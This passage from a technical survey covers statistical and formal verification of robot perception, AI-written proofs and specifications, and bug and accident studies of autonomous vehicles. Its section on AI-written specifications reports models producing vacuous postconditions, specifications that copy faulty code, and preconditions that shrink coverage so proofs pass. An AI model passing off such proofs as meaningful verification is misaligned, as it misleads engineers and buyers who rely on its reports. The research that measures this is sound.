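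The guarantee also averages over situations. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, the bound might hold for 99% of the day images and only 59% of the night images, and still hold for 95% overall. An engineer with enough images can calibrate day and night separately, but cannot do so for every individual scene. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for every particular input if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

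### From one image to a whole run

A robot relies on perception at every step, so with 95% coverage per step, about five errors will exceed the bound in a run of 100 steps. The simplest remedy is to apply the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. To keep the total within 5% over 100 steps, the engineer can allow only a 0.05% chance of failure per step. That requires at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration errors for each step, and so 1,999 recorded runs. With exactly that number, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single unusual image can determine it.

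The engineer can instead treat a whole run as one sample. With 99 recorded runs, the engineer takes the largest error from each and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the bound. The error in a new run of the same kind then stays within the bound from start to finish with a probability of at least 95%. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

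The disadvantage is that the largest errors in a run determine the bound for the whole run. If a camera misjudges distances by two metres at one sharp corner and by 20 centimetres everywhere else, the bound will be about two metres everywhere.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* divides the robot's possible states into regions. Each region has its own bound on perception error, calculated from the largest error that each run produced there. A search program chooses the regions' boundaries and how to divide the 5% failure allowance among them. Reachability analysis then applies the bounds for whichever regions the robot could be in. By the union bound over the regions, the robot stays inside the calculated reachable sets for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

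The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. A network estimated the first car's position from deliberately blurred images, and the second car used laser scans. For each car, they recorded 4,000 runs and kept 2,000 for testing. They compared their method with an earlier one whose bounds vary with time rather than place. The table gives the version of each method that produced the smallest reachable sets.

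| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

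The improvement was substantial for Mountain Car but required five times as much computation. For the racing car, the improvement was about one centimetre. Both analyses assume the car's physics are known, and the racing model ignores tyre slip.

### Calculating the probability of failure

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a failure is, whereas reachability analysis shows only whether one is possible. The engineer describes the robot as a finite set of states, with a probability for each move between them, and a tool such as PRISM computes the probability of reaching a failure.

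An early example for perception is the taxiing aircraft that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed. They ran Boeing's experimental taxiing network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one state with another. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
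| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages replace the camera and the network in the model. When the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, its controller receives "left" 30.4% of the time and steers accordingly. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than eight metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the model's size does not depend on the size of the network. But the percentages are only estimates. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used confidence intervals instead, the calculation could not cover more than four steps in two hours.

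They also added a run-time guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network's heading estimate was correct for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row.

The model gives each picture an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row almost never happen in it. On a real aircraft, a dirty lens could cause all ten. The model also treats heading errors as independent. If an aircraft keeps pointing to the right, the model gives a 5.4% chance that the network will classify it as straight three times in a row, but the chance could be close to 38% if the error is caused by a long shadow that stays in view.

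Cleaveland and colleagues apply model checking to an emergency brake in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. In their model, perception either detects the obstacle or misses it, so the analysis covers missed obstacles, which a bound on distance error cannot. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. For example, if a detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%.

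That interval describes the average over a bin, but a detector may do better at the near end than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. The model checker uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. Their theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the resulting range contains the true probability of a safe run. The guarantee holds only if the widening is large enough, which they have not proved.

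They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with the detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, they recorded 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a steady 6 metres per second. They then tested the emergency brake 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times (66%). The calculated range was consistent with this result for every bin width, while a model that used the plain percentages, without confidence intervals, was wrong for all of them.

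### When using the bound changes the robot's behaviour

A robot can also use conformal prediction while it operates. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible states instead of its single best guess. Calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. A program called a shield then permits only actions that are acceptably safe from every state in the set. If the set contains both "centred" and "near the left edge", for instance, the shield may forbid a left turn.

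The shield was tested on a version of the taxiing task, using 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot and 15 combinations of position and heading. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer but produced larger sets, so the robot more often got stuck with no permitted action. It completed more runs at 95% than a robot whose shield used the network's best guess, but fewer at the higher settings.

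Scarbro and colleagues did not prove that the shielded robot is safe. The shield changes which situations the robot meets, and a proof would need calibration images from the situations it meets with the shield active. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating.

The same circularity affects controllers that use conformal prediction to allow for errors in their model of the robot's motion. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system that is always safe under the controller used to collect the calibration data. A controller that accounts for the resulting bound moves the robot differently, which changes the errors, so the safety guarantee can fail. They therefore change the controller in limited steps and collect new data after each one. They also calculate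 how much a step could increase the error and enlarge the bound accordingly.

### When conditions change

A robot's surroundings can change even when its behaviour does not, so a bound derived from daytime images is not guaranteed to hold at night. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the mix of images never changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports large differences between bright and dark images for an aircraft taxiing network. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network judged both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and made one particular heading error in 44. In dark images, it was correct in 499 and made that heading error in 621.

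The calibration data have to match the conditions of use, but the training data do not. In the Mountain Car study, the researchers had not trained the network on blurred images, but the bounds were still valid because the calibration images had the same blur as the test images.

The engineer can enlarge the bound to allow for a limited change. Suppose no event's probability changes by more than two percentage points when the robot moves from the test site to the street. A bound with 97% coverage at the test site then has at least 95% coverage on the street, so the engineer can use the 97th smallest of the 99 errors as the bound. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a run-time monitor that widens its bounds in this way and triggers a safety override when the worst case within them would break a requirement.

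It is hard to know how large the change can be. If some events could become five percentage points more likely, the engineer would need 100% coverage at the test site, and no finite number of samples can guarantee that. Fog could easily change the probability of a large error by more than five points.

A better reply is to collect data in the new environment and check the old model against them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* first builds a model with an interval for each perception probability and calculates the lowest chance of a safe run that the intervals allow. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old intervals. The final guarantee gives both the confidence that the model still applies and the minimum probability that a run is safe if it does.

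The researchers tried this on a simulated robot heading for a target whose position it could only estimate. The confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from unchanged conditions, and zero in ten with a large added error. Even the mildest of these ten cut the robot's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether the model should still apply. The confidence figure is the median over all the robot's states, so it could stay high if perception became much worse in a few dangerous ones. Their theorem covers a stricter version that uses the worst state, but they found that version unreliable where data were scarce.

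Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system is running. A car could estimate the distance to a parked vehicle by camera and compare the estimate with a precise laser measurement a moment later. If the bound has 95% coverage, about five in 100 independent comparisons should exceed it. If 15 do, the conditions have almost certainly changed, and the car can slow down or hand over control. But the car needs to get the true values in time and make enough comparisons to show a pattern, so it may miss a pedestrian in unfamiliar fog before the check raises an alarm.

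### Rare failures

Safety targets for vehicles are far stricter than 95%. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance that all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. If *p* is more than 3/*n*, this chance is below *e*⁻³, or about 5%. So *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

To support a claim of no more than one failure per hundred million hours, an engineer needs about 300 million hours without a failure. That is 34,000 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever somebody retrains the network. Conformal prediction has the same limit, because bounding the failure probability at one in a hundred million requires 99,999,999 calibration samples.

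Smaller experiments show the same effect. The simulated robot with the uncertain target succeeded in all 1,000 runs under unchanged conditions, but the 99% confidence interval for its success rate still extended down to 99.47%. In the taxiing data, the network never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues left such unobserved mistakes out of their confidence calculation, although the data are compatible with a rate of one in 700.

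Engineers can try to calculate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones. Suppose two sensors each fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, a claim that only about 30,000 failure-free hours of testing per sensor can support. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a hundred million hours. But if something such as heavy snow disables both once in a million hours, the true rate is about 100 times higher, and the tests would probably not reveal it. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the independence assumption, and testing that assumption directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

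For less demanding targets, statistics alone can be enough. A company that accepts one minor collision per 100,000 hours from its slow warehouse robots needs 300,000 hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 robots can log those hours in about four months, provided the warehouse stays much the same.

### Why memory safety needs no such data

A proof that the nearest-obstacle function never reads outside its array covers every possible array of 360 numbers, no matter how often a particular scan occurs. The proof also holds for a scan designed by an attacker, whereas a statistical guarantee fails because an attacker's choices are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Nobody has to repeat the proof when the robot moves to another country or starts working at night, as long as its preconditions still hold.

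In the 72-sector navigation code, a calculated direction of exactly 360 degrees makes the code read outside its array. That value might not occur once in 300 million hours of driving, but a proof tool cannot complete a proof of memory safety until a programmer has ruled it out.

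## Tests of AI-written proofs and specifications

Until recently, specialists had to write any proof that navigation code never reads a nonexistent sector, so few robot programs had one. AI models can now write such proofs in very large numbers. A proof checker accepts or rejects each one, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But a proof can pass the checker even if the specification describes the wrong behavior.

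### One theorem for 239 programs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. The AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with random inputs.

OSS-Fuzz relies on small programs called fuzz tests. Each passes an array of bytes to a library, which might try to read it as an XML file. OSS-Fuzz runs the test on huge numbers of inputs and records every crash. Whoever writes a fuzz test does not have to know the right output for any input.

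Claude's proofs cover the same small programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 of them and gives the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. For a program *P*, the theorem is roughly:

For every input *b* of up to 64 megabytes, *P* exits normally when it runs on *b*.

The project needed a single mathematical description of the processor, from the RISC-V family, and a single definition of a normal exit. Software could then turn existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Only the program, *P*, changes from one theorem to the next, and nobody had to define a valid XML file for the prover. The number of possible inputs has more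 than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not try them all.

Reported proof lengths differ because they count different things. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total for all 239 programs. OpenNET reports the same total, along with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. At that length, 239 programs would need 143 million lines, so the average proof must be somewhat longer. Even 600,000 lines is more than the whole proof of the seL4 kernel, although the seL4 proof establishes full functional correctness and these do not.

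Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML. The proofs have limitations similar to those of earlier ones. According to OpenNET, the guarantee does not cover errors involving several threads, dynamically linked libraries or misbehaving hardware. A proof about a fuzz test also does not cover library functions that the test never calls.

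An engineer could state the same theorem for an object detector, because an uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about six megabytes, well under the limit. Robot programs that run continuously on several threads would need a different version. The specification would still be short and reusable, but a detector that never detects anything would also satisfy it.

Automated tools can use crashes to find bugs because a crash means much the same thing in every program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with AI models, and the simplest worked best. A detector that misses a pedestrian has this kind of bug, because the program keeps running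 normally.

### Specifications from published standards

AI-written proofs can show that code produces the right output, not only that it doesn't crash, when somebody has already defined that output. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes such proofs for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. They cover Microsoft's Rust code for SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key. Public standards define the right output for both algorithms.

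The work has four main steps:

1. An AI agent helps translate the standard into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The translation keeps the standard's structure, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line.
2. Engineers run the translation on official test inputs with known outputs.
3. A tool called Aeneas converts the Rust code into a second Lean program.
4. AI agents write a proof that the two Lean programs always give the same result on valid inputs, and Lean checks it.

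One step of ML-KEM transforms an array of 256 numbers. The standard defines this step with three nested loops that use powers of 17. Microsoft's Rust version looks quite different and has separate code for different processors, but a theorem guarantees that it produces the result the standard specifies. The guarantee still depends on people reviewing some parts, including short descriptions of special processor instructions.

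People therefore read specifications and leave most of the proofs to machines. Google DeepMind divided the work this way for the encryption in the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, about 250 for every line that people have to trust. The roughly 26,000 trusted lines include the specifications and a description of the processor. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone.

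Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition and in practice means whatever the program CPython does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

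Anthropic and Theorem took both routes in smaller parts of their project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran the interpreter and real Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, about 850 programs, involved known edge cases. The evidence that the interpreter matches real Python is therefore statistical, much as it is in conformance tests for a perception contract. But each Python test takes little effort, because CPython supplies the expected answer in a fraction of a second.

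No standard defines the correct list of pedestrians for every photograph, and perception has no reference implementation comparable to CPython. An engineer could ask an AI model to translate an existing detector into Lean and prove that a faster version always gives the same output. This would help catch errors introduced during optimisation, but the specification would also require the faster version to miss every pedestrian the old detector misses.

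### What an accepted proof may leave out

If nobody supplies a specification, an AI model has to write one, and the proof checker will accept a very weak one. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in short programming exercises. They separate three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's contract refer to the separate specification that states what it should do?
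- Does the specification match the original request?

The first experiment reproduced an earlier system in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and software translates it into Python. The system ran ten times per exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. The last two rows of the table show shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
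| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | About 11% |
| With a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition. The verifier had still proved some things about them, such as termination, which puts them close to the silver level on the SPARK scale, but it had not proved that they compute the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues attribute much of this to the earlier system's instructions, whose example program has no postcondition either. They also warn that the last row understates quality, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

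The second experiment used the researchers' own system, which rejects any component whose contract ignores the specification. They translated its fully verified programs into Rust and ran them on hidden tests. On one set of exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 did (14.8%). Faults in the translation or the tests could explain some of these failures, but a specification that uses the right concept and defines it too loosely would also cause them. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

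A program could have a proof and pass its tests even when its specification was inadequate. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that did both, only 535 (41%) met a stricter standard, which required, among other things, that the precondition match a reference and the postcondition reject outputs known to be wrong. Most of the others were apparently correct programs with inadequate specifications.

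A specification can also copy a program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that three AI models wrote for faulty programs. Among the cases where the faulty program passed verification, more than half for each model had a specification that followed the faulty code, rather than one that was merely too weak. The share was 82% for GPT-5.5.

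An AI model could easily make this mistake with the nearest-obstacle function. Suppose it reads a version that discards minus infinity, the reading for an object right up against the sensor. It might reasonably write "return the smallest finite reading" as the postcondition. The proof would succeed, but the specification would allow the robot to keep driving while touching a chair.

*VerusEval* (2026), a framework for testing AI-written contracts for Rust, notes that a contract still passes verification if its precondition excludes valid inputs. A model that struggles to prove a property of scans with infinite readings could add the precondition that every reading is finite. In a large hall where some beams in every scan never return, the theorem would then cover none of the robot's scans.

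The worst case is a set of assumptions that contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from mathematics in which a formal theorem looked faithful to its source, but two of its assumptions could not both be true. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid but established nothing. Something similar could happen with a laser scanner if one assumption were that every reading is within 175 millimetres of the true distance, and another that at least one beam gives plus infinity because the wall is out of range. Each sounds sensible, but no building satisfies both, so a tool could use them to prove that the robot never hits anything.

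Software can detect many of these contradictions. The method in *Beyond LLM Judge* replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. An engineer can also use a solver to look for a scene that satisfies all the assumptions. Neither check would detect that the assumptions leave out a shelf, because they can be consistent without it.

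### A verified program that still crashed

Even when specifications are good, readers still need to know which code they cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged, but it is still a strong property for a program that does compress files.

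The author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then removed the theorems and documentation, so as not to reveal that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- **The archive reader**, which had no proofs, trusted the file size given in a ZIP file's header. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
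- **Lean's own runtime system** added 24 to a requested array size without checking for overflow. For the largest possible request, the sum wrapped around to 23 bytes, and the program could then write far past the end of that space.

The second bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and every proof about a running Lean program had assumed that the runtime was correct. But the audit is mostly good news for verification, because 105 million attempts failed to break the part with proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* draws on cryptographic software to argue that proofs can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. In a robot, most of the remaining software would be perception.

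### A memory-safe Linux and a correct Linux

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, included a version of the Linux operating system free of memory errors in a set of predictions, but not a correct version of Linux. The distinction fits the evidence so far. Proving Linux memory-safe would take a very large number of proofs, but the property is already defined, whereas proving it correct would first require somebody to define what every driver, file system and scheduling decision should do.

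Even proving memory safety takes a lot of work. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, tried to prove that part of the Linux driver for USB cameras is free of a known memory bug. The driver goes through the camera's description of its video formats twice, first to count the entries and then to store them in an array. If the first pass counts too few, the second writes past the end of the array. The company proved that the count is never too low, which is the core of the problem, but the full theorem still depends on four unproved lemmas.

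The zlib proof shows that parts of Linux could also be proved correct wherever a published standard exists. For a robot, the finished camera proof would mean that no webcam could corrupt the kernel's memory through this bug, but it would not make the images any easier to interpret.

### Drafting a perception contract

AI models might still help with perception if they can draft the missing requirements, contracts and assumptions about the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues expect models to be useful for extracting requirements from ordinary documents, translating expert knowledge into logical conditions, and pointing out missing assumptions. But they argue that engineers should not treat a model as an authority on whether the result is right. They want every draft to pass checks of its syntax, types, satisfiability, connection to the system's requirements, and agreement with how the system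 behaves.

Suppose a model reads the design documents for the braking car, which can tolerate an overestimate of up to 1.5 metres, and drafts a contract for the camera software. The table shows these checks, along with one for closed-loop safety, applied to this example.

| Check | What can carry it out | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types | A compiler | A distance in metres compared with a bound in millimetres |
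| Satisfiability | A solver | Assumptions that no road can meet together |
| Closed-loop safety | A reachability tool | An allowed error of 3 metres |
| Connection to requirements | An engineer | A contract that mentions cars but not cyclists |
| Agreement with behaviour | Tests against measured distances | Overestimates of 2 metres in heavy rain |

Software can do the first three quickly, so a model can try many drafts and keep only those that support a safety proof. This could save much of the manual work behind proofs like those for the waypoint-following safety net.

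The fourth check needs someone who knows what the car is for. SymCrypt's reviewers can check a doubtful line against the standard, but there is no equivalent reference for deciding whether "obstacle" should include a plastic bag, and two competent engineers may disagree. Confusing logical notation makes the review harder, so Microsoft's practice of showing engineers each theorem's preconditions and postconditions on a separate page would be worth copying.

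Missing assumptions are even harder to test for. A model trained on thousands of accident reports and sensor manuals might well suggest hazards such as overhanging shelves, glass doors and low sun, including some that a tired engineer would forget. Each suggestion is easy to test by putting up a shelf or driving at sunset. But nobody can test whether the list is complete. If the model leaves out black cars that absorb laser light, nothing in the contract shows the omission.

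The fifth check requires measured true values. A model could label camera images more cheaply than people can, but if it misses the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector, their labels will match and the test will pass. A laser measurement or a surveyed test track is better evidence because it is less likely to fail in the same way.

### Whether cheap proofs close the gap

Before most of these results existed, Kleppmann (2025) made the optimists' case in *Prediction*. He expected AI to make proofs so cheap that verification would become mainstream. He argued that language models are suited to writing proofs because hallucinations do no harm if a checker rejects them and makes the model try again. He would also prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. The results for the 123 libraries, SymCrypt and Signal all support his argument about cost. There is no obvious reason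 why robot software should be different, and engineers could soon routinely expect crash-free drivers, message handling and navigation code.

Sceptics start from what the proof checker leaves unchecked. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial difficulty in each step from one to the next. AI-written proofs have made the step from specification to implementation far easier. Vempaty and colleagues' results suggest that the step from properties to specification remains unreliable, even for exercises that can be described in a paragraph and whose mistakes hidden tests can expose. For software that interprets a street scene, the step from implementation to reality also depends on a sensor.

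Measured by the number of proofs, the gap between memory safety and perception is widening, since proofs of memory safety now come by the hundred, unlike proofs of correct perception. AI-written proofs still help perception indirectly, by preventing crashes that would interrupt it and by making it easier to calculate how much error a controller can tolerate. They do little to establish conformance. If a safety claim depends on hours of operation without a collision, a company still has to run its robots for that long, however quickly a model can write proofs.

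People may also read too much into the word "verified", as non-experts did in the HACMS project. A buyer who hears that a robot comes with a million lines of checked proof could easily assume that some of it covers pedestrians. Vempaty and colleagues recommend reporting a check on the specifications alongside the number of programs a verifier accepted. The equivalent for a robot would be to publish the perception assumptions and their supporting test data with the theorem.

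## What fails in deployed robots, and what engineers report

How much the missing perception proofs matter depends on how robots fail in use. Much of the public evidence comes from bug reports and fixes in open-source software repositories. Memory errors and crashes are a minority of the faults recorded there, but the records also contain very little about missed pedestrians.

### Bugs in self-driving software

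Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined the driving systems Apollo and Autoware as they stood in mid-2019. They searched for accepted code changes whose titles or tags contained words such as "fix", "defect" or "error". Two researchers separately labelled each change by cause, symptom and location, then met to settle disagreements. The study found 499 bugs, counting some more than once because they fit several categories.

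| Cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation of an algorithm | 139 | 27.9% |
| Wrong configuration | 136 | 27.3% |
| Wrong or missing conditions | 50 | 10.0% |
| Wrong documentation | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wrong assignment or starting value | 47 | 9.4% |
| Wrong numerical calculation | 29 | 5.8% |
| Memory | 15 | 3.0% |
| Concurrency | 6 | 1.2% |
| Other | 28 | 5.6% |

The memory row understates what a proof of run-time safety could prevent, because other mistakes also cause crashes. In total, 61 bugs, or about 12%, involved memory or made the software crash or hang. A proof could not have prevented all of these, since 13 of the crashes came from faulty configuration. But the repository may be missing silent errors like VFH+'s read of array element −1.

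Proofs of run-time safety look less useful if we consider only the 140 bugs that affected the driving itself, such as the car's speed, trajectory or position in its lane. Wrong algorithms caused half of these bugs, while memory errors and concurrency errors caused one each. In a typical report, an Autoware developer noticed that the steering became unstable when the car reached its last waypoint. Fixing a wrong algorithm took 104 lines of code on average, so these bugs were seldom single-character typos.

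Garcia and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions on safety, because reports of software crashes rarely indicated whether the car could still drive safely, and only five of the 499 bugs were explicitly labeled as safety or security issues.

Planning software had 135 bugs, compared with 83 in perception and 57 in the software that estimates the car's position. These counts may understate perception problems because a repository mostly records changes to code. When a network misses a pedestrian, engineers can collect more images and retrain it without filing a bug report. Only four of the 499 bugs involved mistakes in processing obstacles that the car had detected, but self-driving cars probably misjudge obstacles more often than that count suggests.

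Later studies have the same limitation. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) again examined Apollo and Autoware and recorded 2,473 symptoms, of which 364 led to corrections in how data flows through the program. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. About 31% concerned the interface with particular car models and 26% planning and control. The openpilot study had a category for faults in the neural network, but it too relied on what users and developers had chosen to report. All these counts are given without the number of hours driven, so they can't show how often anything fails.

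### Bugs between a robot's parts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, looked at faults in the exchanges between a robot's programs, its hardware and its surroundings. They found 364 such bugs in ten open-source projects and randomly selected a third. Three researchers labelled these 121 bugs in repeated rounds until the categories stopped changing, and could determine the effects of 86:

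| Effect | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software crash | 27 | 31% |
| Other faults in carrying out a task | 30 | 35% |
| False picture of the robot or its surroundings | 16 | 19% |
| Faulty plan | 9 | 10% |
| Task ignored or wrongly rejected | 4 | 5% |

Crashes make up a larger share of bugs here than in Apollo and Autoware, but the shares are not comparable because Chen and colleagues collected only interaction bugs. Their examples show why crashes matter in a machine that moves. In one case, a request to cancel a task crashed the control software, and the robot kept driving even after hitting an obstacle. In another, an unhandled error left a robot repeating its last speed command. A third robot's planner crashed when several obstacles approached at once, because a routine for clearing obstacles from the map received a line whose two ends were the same point. An engineer trying to prove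 that routine free of run-time errors would have had to deal with this case.

The robots misperceived their surroundings because of ordinary coding mistakes, not because networks failed to recognise something. A camera driver used the wrong calibration data, which made a flat floor appear sloped. A wheel controller gave the robot's turning speed the wrong sign. The proof that SND has no run-time errors would not have detected that kind of mistake.

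An engineer could have specified the correct sign in one line and proved that the controller met that specification, without describing the robot's surroundings. The calibration fault is harder, because a proof about the conversion formula would assume that the calibration data belonged to the camera in use. Ordinary program verification could therefore catch some perception faults, but engineers have not yet used it to do so.

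### What testers find when they have a specification

Developers can notice a crash without defining correct behaviour. Other faults are easier to overlook, which may partly explain how often each appears in the records. Some evidence comes from *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), in which Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues replayed recorded messages to robots with some values altered. They checked whether the software crashed and whether it broke any invariants, which in their study are safety rules that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

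The testers found 27 bugs in one commercial system, an unmanned ground vehicle that came with a written safety specification, and they found 22 of those only because of the invariants. In four open-source systems, where the testers had to work out rules from the documentation, invariants accounted for 9 of 34 bugs. The more likely reason for the difference is that the ground vehicle's specification gave the testers more to check, though the systems themselves may have differed that much. Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that most automatic testing tools for ROS look only for crashes, memory errors and concurrency faults.

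Several of the violated rules can be checked without any knowledge of the robot's surroundings. ArduPilot limited a drone's speed along each horizontal axis but not its overall speed, so a drone with a limit of 5 metres per second on each axis could fly diagonally at 7.1. Several robots exceeded their speed limits after receiving a negative number or a NaN, the value that also makes the nearest-obstacle function fail.

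Most of the systems that Zizyte and colleagues tested had no testable safety specification in their design documents. Specifications are therefore missing outside perception too, but somebody could write one for a speed limit in an afternoon.

Developers may not fix a violation even when they know about it. The testers reported that one robot's arm could strike the robot's body. The developers left the fault in place, and the arm later struck the body and destroyed the tool at the end of the arm.

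### Three accidents with no crash in the software

Accident and recall records include failures that bug repositories leave out, but they over-represent cases that injured people or drew publicity. In the three cases below, as far as the public record shows, the programs kept running and executed their code as written.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 driverless cars after minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, and the company had already updated the software. The cars may have failed to detect a barrier or may have treated it as something they could drive through. Either way, a guarantee that the car detects any barrier blocking its path in time to stop would have prevented the collisions. Proving this would require a model of how every kind of chain and gate appears to the car's sensors. A bound on distance error would not have been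 enough, because it doesn't cover a barrier that the car never reports.

In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response.

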